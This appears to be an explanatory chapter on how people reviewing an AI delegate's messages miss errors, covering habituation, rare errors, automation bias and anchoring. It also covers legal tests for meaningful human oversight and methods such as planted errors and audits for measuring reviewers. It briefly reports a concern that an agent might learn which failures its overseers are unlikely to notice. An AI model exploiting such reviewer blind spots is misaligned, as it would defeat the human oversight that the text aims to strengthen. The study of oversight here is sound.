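An employee with 14 seconds to review each message will miss errors because she has too little time. But the people who preferred an AI agent's indiscreet draft had only one short message to read, so lack of time can't be the only reason reviewers miss problems. Psychologists and economists have studied several others. Distinguishing them is useful because a reviewer who has stopped looking needs different help from one who looks carefully but lacks the facts to judge.

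### Requests that all look alike

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that the brain forms a model of a warning on first seeing it and compares later warnings with that model. If they seem to match, the person relies on the memory, without deciding to, and barely examines the screen.

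The researchers first used brain scans and eye tracking to show that attention to repeated warnings fell over a five-day week. They then tested behaviour on people's own phones. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The students were told to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had to pass a quiz on those four.

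At first, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so reviewers can become less careful without seeing hundreds of prompts.

Students whose warnings changed became careless much more slowly than those whose warnings stayed the same, even though nothing bad happened to either group when they ignored a warning. Learning that warnings could be safely ignored therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. Students also still cared about the risk, rating their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 after three weeks.

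Maria's approval requests would probably share the same layout and buttons, with a different sentence in the middle. In the students' warnings, too, the permissions changed from app to app even when the design didn't. If her delegate asks for approval five times a day, Maria will see about as many requests as the students did, and could start pressing "approve" out of habit within weeks. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, refusals fell even within a single session.

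### Errors that seldom come

People also miss things more often when they are rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search a series of displays for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

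The early explanation was that people who rarely find anything become readier to answer "nothing there" (a criterion shift, in signal detection theory). Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each looked for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task.

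People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the analysis accounted for this, the rarity of the target explained little more. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, because the statistical case for mind wandering as the only cause was narrow, and that conclusion would contradict two decades of research. People also took slightly longer over displays with no target when their minds had wandered. So a reviewer may spend a minute on a message without reading it.

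If this carries over to text, Maria will catch a smaller share of her delegate's errors as it improves. If, for illustration, she missed errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, then in every 1,000 statements she would miss 35 errors from a delegate that is wrong half the time and 3 from one that is wrong 1% of the time. She is much better off with the second delegate, but each wrong statement it makes is four times as likely to get past her. A bad remark about Ben's illness would harm him just as much even if it were the only one that month.

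Experiments may therefore make reviewers look better than they are. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and people might have blocked a smaller share of it if only one action in a hundred had been overreach.

### Trusting the system to have checked

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how automation bias, in settings such as aviation, leads people to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. Maria would make the first mistake if her delegate's report mentioned no omissions and she therefore assumed the delegate had raised the login fault, and the second if she approved a wrong sentence because the delegate had proposed it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traces both overreliance and complacency to how people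 divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds.

Whether reviewers correct mistakes depends a good deal on how much work it takes to disagree. The safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. This fits the difference between programmers, who accept nearly everything, and doctors, who ignore most drafts. If Maria can approve a message with one click but has to write her own after rejecting one, she will probably approve some messages she dislikes.

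Experts seem less prone to automation bias, at least in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who gained by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did something like their real job. This is encouraging for Maria, because she knows her own opinions best.

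Even expert reviewers can be misled by AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to match the system's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but the advice was presumably good in many of the 560, so the rate must have been higher when the advice was bad. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon right answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

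### Never finding out about mistakes

A reviewer who trusts a delegate too much could learn from its mistakes to trust it less, but only if they hear about those mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong one with others.

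When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, which the researchers count as no real difference. Trust was high from the start rather than building up gradually, and it fell only when people saw the chatbot get something wrong.

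These results support Andersson and Elmqvist's untested argument that colleagues can't learn when to trust a delegate. Reviewers have the same problem. If Maria's chief of staff approves a wrong statement about her opinion and nobody complains, he has no reason to read the next one more carefully.

The questions were hard, though. People got only 47% right in a trial run with two possible answers per question, so participants had little knowledge with which to judge the chatbot's arguments. The chief of staff is in a similar position when guessing at Maria's opinion, but Maria herself usually isn't.

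### Reading the draft before forming a view

People who see an answer before deciding for themselves tend to start from it and adjust too little, which is called anchoring. Even people who have already formed a view move towards an answer they are shown. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people estimated the chance that each of two answers was correct, saw a language model's guess and estimated again. They moved towards the guess even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the guessed answer to about 83%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers moved less, from 50% to about 74%, and were more accurate when the guess was wrong.

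Maria will often have no view of her own before she reads the draft. Suppose an engineer asks whether customers could test the new version in February. The delegate drafts "Maria would welcome a small test". She finds this sensible and approves it. This is hard to call a mistake, since she now holds that view. But she might just as readily have approved "Maria would rather wait until the login fault is fixed". If so, the delegate formed the opinion, and Maria's approval shows only that she had no objection.

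When people review a draft of their own opinion, the draft can change that opinion. A draft can also anchor someone checking a sales figure, but the true figure stays the same.

### When it pays to check less

Habituation and anchoring lead people into mistakes, but approving without checking can also be a reasonable choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board that they hardly control. The paper is about companies and their staff, but the logic carries over to Maria and her delegate:

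1. The delegate looks for a good reply to a question, and finds one with probability e.
2. Maria can study the question too. She learns enough to judge it with probability E, and a higher E costs her more time, g(E).
3. If she learns enough, she picks the reply that is best for her, worth B.
4. If she doesn't, she accepts the delegate's proposal. On average this is worth α × B, where α is higher the better the delegate's choices match hers (1 is a perfect match).
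5. If neither has an answer, nobody sends a reply, and she gets nothing.

Her expected gain is therefore

**E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)**

If she hadn't studied the question, she would still have gained α × e × B on average from the delegate. Studying adds only the difference, so she should continue until

**(1 − αe) × B = g′(E)**

where g′(E) is the cost of a little more study. The left side shrinks as the delegate becomes more capable (higher e) or more like her (higher α). It grows with the stakes, B.

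Suppose the best reply is worth $100 and study costs her $50 × E². The table compares one mediocre delegate (e = 0.5, α = 0.6), one good delegate (e = 0.9, α = 0.9), and five good delegates that share her time.

| | One mediocre delegate | One good delegate | Five good delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria knows enough to judge | 70% | 19% | 4% |
| She accepts a proposal she can't judge | 15% | 73% | 87% |
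| Her net gain per reply | $55 | $83 | $81 |

With five good delegates, Maria keeps formal authority because she can still overrule any reply, but the delegates have real authority over 87% of the replies. She has no reason to regret this, because she gains far more than she did when she checked the mediocre delegate's work closely. Checking more diligently would make her worse off.

This argument depends on the assumption in step 4 that accepting an unread proposal is better on average than sending nothing. That is probably true for a routine reply, but it is not true for a statement about Ben's absence, so Maria should refuse any such statement she has no time to read. The argument therefore justifies accepting unread proposals only where a bad statement does little harm.

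Deadlines have much the same effect as overload. When delay makes a decision less valuable, the principal investigates briefly, or not at all if she trusts the agent enough. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept a document if they get involved only once it arrives. Maria is in the same position whenever people in a live meeting want an answer within a few turns.

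The paper also covers after-the-fact review, where the principal can reverse a decision but doing so is a burden. She will reverse it only if leaving the mistake in place would be worse for her. If withdrawing a statement would take Maria an hour of awkward phone calls, she may let a small misstatement stand even though she noticed it, so her silence doesn't show that she agreed with it.

One part of the theory doesn't apply to AI delegates. Human subordinates put in more effort when their boss seldom overrules them, so in the theory a company does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded. Rejecting a language model's drafts doesn't reduce its effort, so Maria doesn't get this benefit from being too busy to read them.

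The delegate can also gain real authority by choosing what Maria sees. If it asks whether she prefers 14 or 21 March, for example, it has already ruled out April. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that propose options and frame the trade-offs between them, while managers keep the sign-off.

### Better advice and less effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* proposes and tests a similar theory about AI advice. Suppose checking always reveals the right answer, but is worth the effort only if it raises the reviewer's chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. A reviewer who is 85% sure of the advice should check it, and will always be right. If better AI leaves her 92% sure, she should skip the check, and will be wrong 8% of the time. The better advice makes her decisions less accurate, though a perfect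 system would remove the problem.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from test scores. Some recruiters worked alone, while others had AI advice and knew roughly how accurate it was. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

| AI advice | Advice followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
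|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |

A fourth group had almost perfect advice and did best. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% system spent ten seconds longer. The experiment is clearer evidence that people work harder when they expect bad advice than that good AI makes them lazy, though writers often cite it for the second claim.

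The gap in correct decisions between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. The group with worse AI did better on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time and effort. He also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. The instructions said one system had performed "very well" and the other "well", so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

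Collins also points out that the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time, so their changes made the results worse. Review improves a delegate's statements only if the reviewer knows something the delegate doesn't. Maria does, because she knows what she thinks, but a chief of staff who overrules the delegate on a hunch could do more harm than one who approves everything.

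### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, the human operator loses practice and loses track of what is happening, but still has to step in when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to people who supervise AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

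One argument is that people who use agents get fewer chances to think problems through, so their skill and judgment weaken. They then rely on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. If developers treat the resulting approvals as evidence of good work, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next review even worse.

This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the evidence it borrows supports some steps better than others.

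| Step in the argument | Evidence cited | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI weakens thinking | Brain recordings (EEG) of people writing essays with a language model | Whether they became worse at finding errors |
| Reviewers lose focus | Programmers' own accounts | How many errors they missed |
| Reviewers use poor shortcuts | Studies of people judging AI-written text and code | Whether supervising AI caused the habit |
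| Careless approvals make agents worse | Studies in which users preferred flattering models | Whether training on tired reviewers' approvals has this effect |

To test the main claim, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months, plant errors to measure how many they catch, and compare them with similar people who didn't supervise agents. None of the evidence in the table comes from such a study. Extending the claim from the operators of Bainbridge's time to people who approve an agent's messages also relies on an analogy, though a reasonable one.

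*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, which it calls a central dilemma. One participant interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". But neither statement is a measurement of skill loss.

Tiredness can also look like lasting damage. In the phone experiment, people's caution partly recovered after a day without warnings, which wouldn't happen if they had lost the ability to recognise a dangerous permission. A rising approval rate, such as the one *Habituation at the Gate* found among reviewers of agents' code, could come from lost skill, habit or well-founded trust.

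Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user is expected to authorise each step as it happens. That difference is real, but it suggests only that adapting will be harder. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* had adapted to some extent by checking more when the stakes were high and less when they were confident in the AI. But some accounts suggested that a reviewer's attention could lapse without the reviewer noticing at the time.

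Maria is unlikely to lose the ability to recognise her own opinions. The other problem Bainbridge describes, losing track of what is happening, is a greater danger to her. If her delegate attends the release meeting every week for three months, she may no longer know which faults the engineers have fixed or why the date moved. She may then have no current opinion to compare with what the delegate said.

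### The reviewer who was not in the room

Even if Maria keeps up with the project and reads every word, she may not know what the words meant to the people who heard them. Suppose the transcript shows an engineer asking, "Is support happy with March?" The delegate answers, "Yes, once the login fault is fixed." This matches her mandate, so she approves it. But the transcript doesn't include slides, and one had just changed the plan from a trial with 20 customers to a release for all 9,000. Her delegate has agreed to a release she would have opposed.

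She could also make the opposite mistake, and object to a remark that everyone present understood as a joke or a hypothetical. Reading more slowly won't prevent either mistake, because the missing information isn't on the page. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the delegate gains real authority just by having attended, because becoming informed takes Maria more effort than it would take someone who was there, so she will learn less before deciding.

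In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved less than half as many unsafe requests when the prompt explained the background, which suggests that context can matter a lot. Those requests were about files, and software had recorded what happened to the files. There is no such record of a glance between two engineers, or of what they agreed in the corridor beforehand.

Maria could ask her delegate to fill in the background, but she would be relying on the system she is supposed to be checking. If it missed the slide, its summary will omit the slide too and still match the transcript. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) holds that approval is substantive only if the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks and genuinely overrule the recommendation. Maria can overrule her delegate at any time, but to find out whether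 she should, she may have to ask a colleague who was at the meeting. Doing that for every statement would take up the colleague's time as well as her own.

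## What counts as real review, and what improves it

If Maria's employer requires a person to approve everything her delegate says, a reviewer could satisfy the rule by clicking "approve" without reading. Legislators and courts have tried to write rules that can't be satisfied this way. Most of these rules cover decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, so few apply to a delegate in a meeting. But a company can borrow from them when writing its own rule.

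### Legal tests

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The current text of its human oversight rule, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

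Most of Article 14 is about what reviewers are able to do. It sets no minimum detection rate, so a company that gave its reviewers a clear screen and good training could probably comply even if they missed most errors.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The list includes recruitment, and the European Commission's *Employment* gives automated job matching as an example. An agent that questions candidates' digital twins for a recruiter would therefore probably be covered, but a delegate that discusses a software release would not.

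Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, the EU's highest court made it harder for companies to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign each decision. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely someone was to repay a loan, and a bank decided whether to lend. A low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", so the court treated the score itself as the decision, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the court also worried about leaving people without protection, including their right to information about the logic behind the decision.

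The court looked at how the bank used the scores rather than at who signed the refusals. But following the scores in almost all cases doesn't prove that nobody checked them, because a careful bank with an excellent score would also follow it nearly every time. For the same reason, a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that nobody checked.

The UK now has the most explicit test. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". This part of the Act came fully into force in February 2026. In draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what a reviewer should do and have:

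- assess the decision while it can still change
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system and its limits
- consider the relevant facts

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, since the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement.

Employers often believe they pass this test when they don't. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the ICO dealt with thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions. In one of its case studies, a manager is trained to review every candidate but looks carefully only at those the software marks green, and glances at those it marks red before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. By the same reasoning, a chief of staff who reads Maria's unusual messages carefully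 but only glances at the others before approving them has reviewed only the unusual ones.

For the intelligence services, the same Act requires only that a person have an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision, so someone who approves everything without reading it would meet this requirement.

California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a decision is exempt if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other information and has the authority to change the result. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, applies the requirements only to "significant" decisions.

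In both the UK and California, real review exempts a company from some obligations, which gives it a reason to overstate what its reviewers do. The AI Act has no such exemption. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as datenrecht.ch summarises them, a system's intended use determines whether it is high-risk, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change that.

In a voluntary framework for AI agents published in January 2026, Singapore's government asks organisations to choose the points at which a person must approve an agent's actions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a related report from an international meeting in Singapore, list human oversight as one of ten principles for managing agents. Another is to give an agent no more access than it needs.

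| Rule | Does it reach Maria's delegate in a release meeting? | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Her company uses the delegate to screen job applicants |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Her company follows its view of Ben almost automatically when deciding whether to keep him |
| UK Act of 2025 | No | It sets Ben's pay and nobody properly reviews the figure |
| California's rules | No | It replaces a person in a significant decision, such as hiring |
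| Singapore's framework | Yes, if her employer adopts it | – |

Article 50 of the AI Act probably does apply to her delegate. It requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require anyone to review what the system says. FEDIL's *AI Act update* lists Article 50 among the obligations in force since 2 August 2026.

### Green's objection

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do most of what the policies require, such as overruling an algorithm only when it is wrong. A policy that relies on them to do so makes a flawed system look safe. Agencies then adopt systems they would otherwise have had to defend, and can blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

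Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public could challenge the agency's evidence.

Others have tried to make oversight testable. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green and share his doubts about current practice, want companies to measure how well their reviewers perform. The ICO's audit guide *Human review* asks organisations to log overruled decisions, give reviewers manageable caseloads, and document how they sample decisions and how much error they will tolerate. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which someone gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

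Green and the ICO's guide both ask for evidence, and differ mainly in what happens without it. Under Green's proposal, the agency can't use the system, whereas the ICO's guide suggests returning to manual review if a system's results drop below an acceptable level. Testing answers Green's objection only if a bad result has consequences. If a company finds that its reviewer catches only 30% of unauthorised promises, it should stop its delegates from making promises until that rate improves.

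Green wrote about governments, whose reviewers judge cases that affect other people. His objection is weaker when Maria checks her own delegate, because she bears much of the harm if she is careless. It is stronger when her employer assigns one person to approve messages for 50 managers and tells customers that "a human reviews every message".

### Deciding before seeing the draft

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to choose first and could then revise their choice, or had to wait for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these three designs than with the immediate suggestion and explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped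 most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

People who decide first can still be influenced by the AI. In two experiments described earlier, everyone gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, but wrong advice still swayed some of them. Neither experiment included people who saw the AI's answer first, so the results can't show how much deciding first helped.

For example, Maria could type a few words, such as "March, if login fixed", before the delegate's draft appears. The software could then show her answer beside the draft, so a missing condition would be easy to notice. If she can't think of anything to type, she probably has no view yet, and the delegate should say that she will reply later. Typing an answer might take ten seconds per statement, which is reasonable for two or three important ones, but with 40 routine emails a day she would be doing much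 of the writing herself.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking the reviewer, at important moments, questions such as what assumption an approval depends on. They don't report how much this helps, and a reviewer who sees the same question every day may start giving the same answer.

### Showing where each claim comes from

Reviewers approve fewer bad requests when they can see the facts behind them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, explaining the background to reviewers cut approvals of unsafe requests by more than half, but they took about twice as long to decide.

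A bare citation is less useful, and may make things worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and warn that explanations can be wrong or anchor the reader. The lawyers' briefs described earlier sometimes cited real cases that didn't support the argument. If the delegate says "Maria supports March (email, 3 February)", a hurried chief of staff may accept the claim just because an email exists. It would be better to show him the sentence itself, "March is fine once the login fault is fixed", next to the delegate's version.

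Showing the source of each statement also helps when the delegate is guessing. If it has to leave the source blank in those cases, the reviewer knows which statements need the most attention.

### Planted errors and random audits

A company can test its reviewers by adding deliberate mistakes to the messages they check. Anthropic did this by replacing a permission prompt with a dangerous command. The software must never send a message with a planted mistake, even if the reviewer approves it.

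Planted errors can also train reviewers. A reviewer who approves one can learn of the mistake immediately, which is useful because people in other experiments stopped trusting an unreliable chatbot only when they saw its mistakes. Planting errors also makes them less rare, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. It is uncertain whether adding a few errors to a queue of emails is enough to help, since the visual search experiments described earlier used simple displays and compared targets that appeared 1% of the time with targets that appeared half the time.

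One planted error for every 20 real messages adds only 5% to the reading, but the indirect drawbacks may be larger. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the results in performance evaluations. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A reviewer who is paid to find planted errors will learn what those errors look like, and may miss real ones that look different. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to a missed error by giving the reviewer a break, a change of task or more training.

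In a random audit, someone rereads a sample of messages that a reviewer has already approved. The auditor finds real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, but only a few. If 2% of approved messages are wrong, an auditor who rereads 100 will find about two. Audits are therefore a good way to estimate how many mistakes there are, but a poor way to catch particular ones. They also come too late to prevent harm that a message has already done.

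### Fewer items, more breaks and better incentives

The evidence for limiting how much one person reviews is mostly indirect. Testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that a limit would help, but even early on they refused only about 17%. Turan's simulation also supported a limit, though Turan assumed that reviewers tire.

Vance and colleagues' phone experiment gives some support for breaks, since people's caution partly recovered after a day without warnings. It gives more support for varying how warnings look, because people became careless much more slowly when the appearance changed. This adds almost no work for the reviewer, though somebody has to design the variations.

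Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, either between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. This works well when any trained person can do the checking. For example, a rested colleague is better than a tired one at spotting whether a message reveals a customer's address. But when the reviewer has to know what Maria thinks about a March release, each replacement knows less about her than the last, and the detection rate could fall even though everyone is alert.

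A limit on volume also achieves little if the company rewards speed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the AI's work is approved. Cigna, by contrast, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared cases.

### A second reviewer

Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of wrong statements. A second reviewer who is equally good and entirely independent would catch 60% of the remaining 40%, for a total of 84%. Three things could lower the real figure.

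Two reviewers may miss the same errors because they lack the same information. If a third of the errors can be spotted only by Maria, two colleagues who each catch 90% of the rest will each catch 60% overall, but only 66% between them. Reviewers may also rely on each other. If each relaxes and catches only 40% of all errors, together they catch 64%, hardly more than one careful person would catch alone. The Delaware lawyer who left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal filed a brief that none of the three had properly checked. A second reviewer who sees that the first has approved a statement may also take that as a reason to approve it. The AI Act's two-person rule is meant to prevent this by requiring each person to verify the match separately.

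A second reviewer therefore helps most when they know something the first doesn't. Maria's chief of staff might check for confidential facts while her deputy checks for promises about the team's work, without either seeing the other's decision.

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on how to use a second reader sparingly. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reports a randomised trial with about 80,000 women. In one group, an AI system scored every scan, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual system. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them, so the higher detection rate may not come from the sorting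 alone. Having one radiologist read the lower-risk scans is safer than leaving some unread.

### Passing on only some items

Automated screening for a delegate usually does let some statements through unread. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many errors the program misses and how much more careful the reviewer becomes. If s is the share of wrong statements that the program refers to the reviewer, and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches, the whole process catches

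**s × d**

Suppose a reviewer who reads every statement catches 50% of the errors, and one who reads only the statements a program refers catches 70% of the errors in them. If the program refers 90% of all errors, the process catches 63%, which is better than reading everything. If it refers 60%, the process catches 42%, which is worse. The program must refer about 71% of errors to match a reviewer who reads everything.

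In Yan's experiment, people didn't become more careful when they had less to review. The screening program referred every case of overreach to them, but they blocked slightly less of it than people who saw everything, and they saved only 22 seconds. Since the experiment lasted only about 11 minutes, the people who saw everything may not have had time to get tired, and screening could help more over a full working day.

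To estimate s, the company has to send the reviewer a random sample of the statements the program would have let through, as well as the ones it refers.

### More friction, or more automation?

These remedies point in different directions. Deciding first and fuller prompts ask more of the reviewer, while screening and fixed limits ask less.

Mitchell and colleagues favor asking more, arguing that reviewers need some friction to think properly and that better tools can't help someone who has stopped using them. They are also wary of letting training settle the matter because, as described earlier, careless approvals could make agents worse. An agent might also learn which of its failures an overseer is unlikely to notice. They think approvals can guide training only if someone checks them against an independent measure of how good the oversight was.

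Anthropic's experience favours automation. Its automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands that only 13.6% of testers refused, and no amount of friction tested so far has produced a gain that large. Automated checks also avoid the problem of boredom, but someone still has to verify that they work. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. They warn that people may struggle to verify the resulting system and call for research on how to do it.

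The two sides overlap in practice. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that requires no judgment, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. They disagree with the advocates of automation mainly about how much of the checking requires judgment. For a delegate, that depends on the kind of error.

A program can recognise a dangerous command without knowing who typed it, and it can often recognise a forbidden topic or a customer's address. A fixed limit, such as never giving the delegate the reason for Ben's absence, works better than either kind of review. But a program can't tell whether Maria would welcome a small test in February if she has never written about it, and a second model would probably find the claim that she would as sensible as the first one did. So it seems best to ask Maria extra questions only about the few statements that commit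 her to something or express a new opinion in her name. Asking them about routine messages would use up the attention she needs for those statements.

### Measuring a detection rate

Most companies could measure how well their reviewers check, though it takes more data than they might expect. The simplest method is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. The number needed for a given precision is roughly

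**n = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) / m²**

where d is the detection rate the company expects and m is the margin of error it will accept, at 95% confidence. If it expects about 70% and wants to be within 10 percentage points, it needs 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1², or 81 planted errors.

| What the company wants to know | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| The detection rate, within 10 points | 81 |
| The detection rate, within 5 points | 323 |
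| Whether a new approval screen raised it from 60% to 80% | 82 before and 82 after |

The last row gives the company an 80% chance of noticing an improvement of that size.

The employee described earlier, who approves 2,000 messages a day for 50 managers, would see 20 planted errors a day if the company planted one for every 100 real messages. The company would have the 81 it needs in just over four days. Maria, who approves about five statements a day, is much harder to test. Even with one planted error for every 20 real statements, she would see one every four days, so 81 would take 324 working days. She could instead take a short test with many errors in it, but she would then expect them and probably catch more than usual. A company could also combine the results of several principals, which would show whether its approval screen works but not whether Maria is careful.

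The planted errors have to resemble the delegate's real ones. If they are all obvious inventions, a reviewer could score 95% and still miss every dropped condition. One way to make realistic errors is to remove the qualification from something Maria wrote, since her original wording is then proof that the new version is wrong. The company should also report results for each kind of error separately, though these estimates will be much rougher. With 81 errors divided among five kinds, each estimate has a margin of error of about 22 points.

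An audit can estimate what share of real errors a reviewer catches. Suppose the same employee reviews 10,000 messages in a week, approves 9,800 and refuses 200.

1. Each of the 50 managers looks at the four refused messages written in their name. They agree that 120 of the 200 were wrong.
2. Each manager also rereads eight approved messages chosen at random, or 400 in all. They find that eight, or 2%, were wrong.
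3. If 2% of all 9,800 approved messages were wrong, the employee missed about 196.
4. She therefore caught 120 of about 316 errors, a detection rate of 38%.

With only eight errors in the sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 24% to 59%. Rereading 1,600 messages would roughly halve that range, but each manager would have to read 32 of them. If the company was counting on 80%, even the smaller audit shows that she falls well short.

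The audit also shows that she refused 80 of roughly 9,700 sound messages, or less than 1%, so excessive refusals don't explain the errors she misses. Without this figure, a company could mistake a reviewer who rejects messages at random for a vigilant one.

Both methods probably overstate how well reviewers perform. A manager who rereads a plausible message may accept an opinion they never held, just as Maria might when she approves one, and the audit will then count the message as correct. Neither method detects omissions unless someone compares the messages with what the manager wanted to say.

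Review times are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who get faster while approving just as much, or who spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. These signs can't give a detection rate, because a reviewer may speed up through practice or look at a message without paying attention. But they can show that a reviewer isn't reading the messages. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 60-word message takes 15 seconds, so a reviewer who regularly approves such messages in three seconds hasn't read them.

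## Who is responsible for what a delegate says

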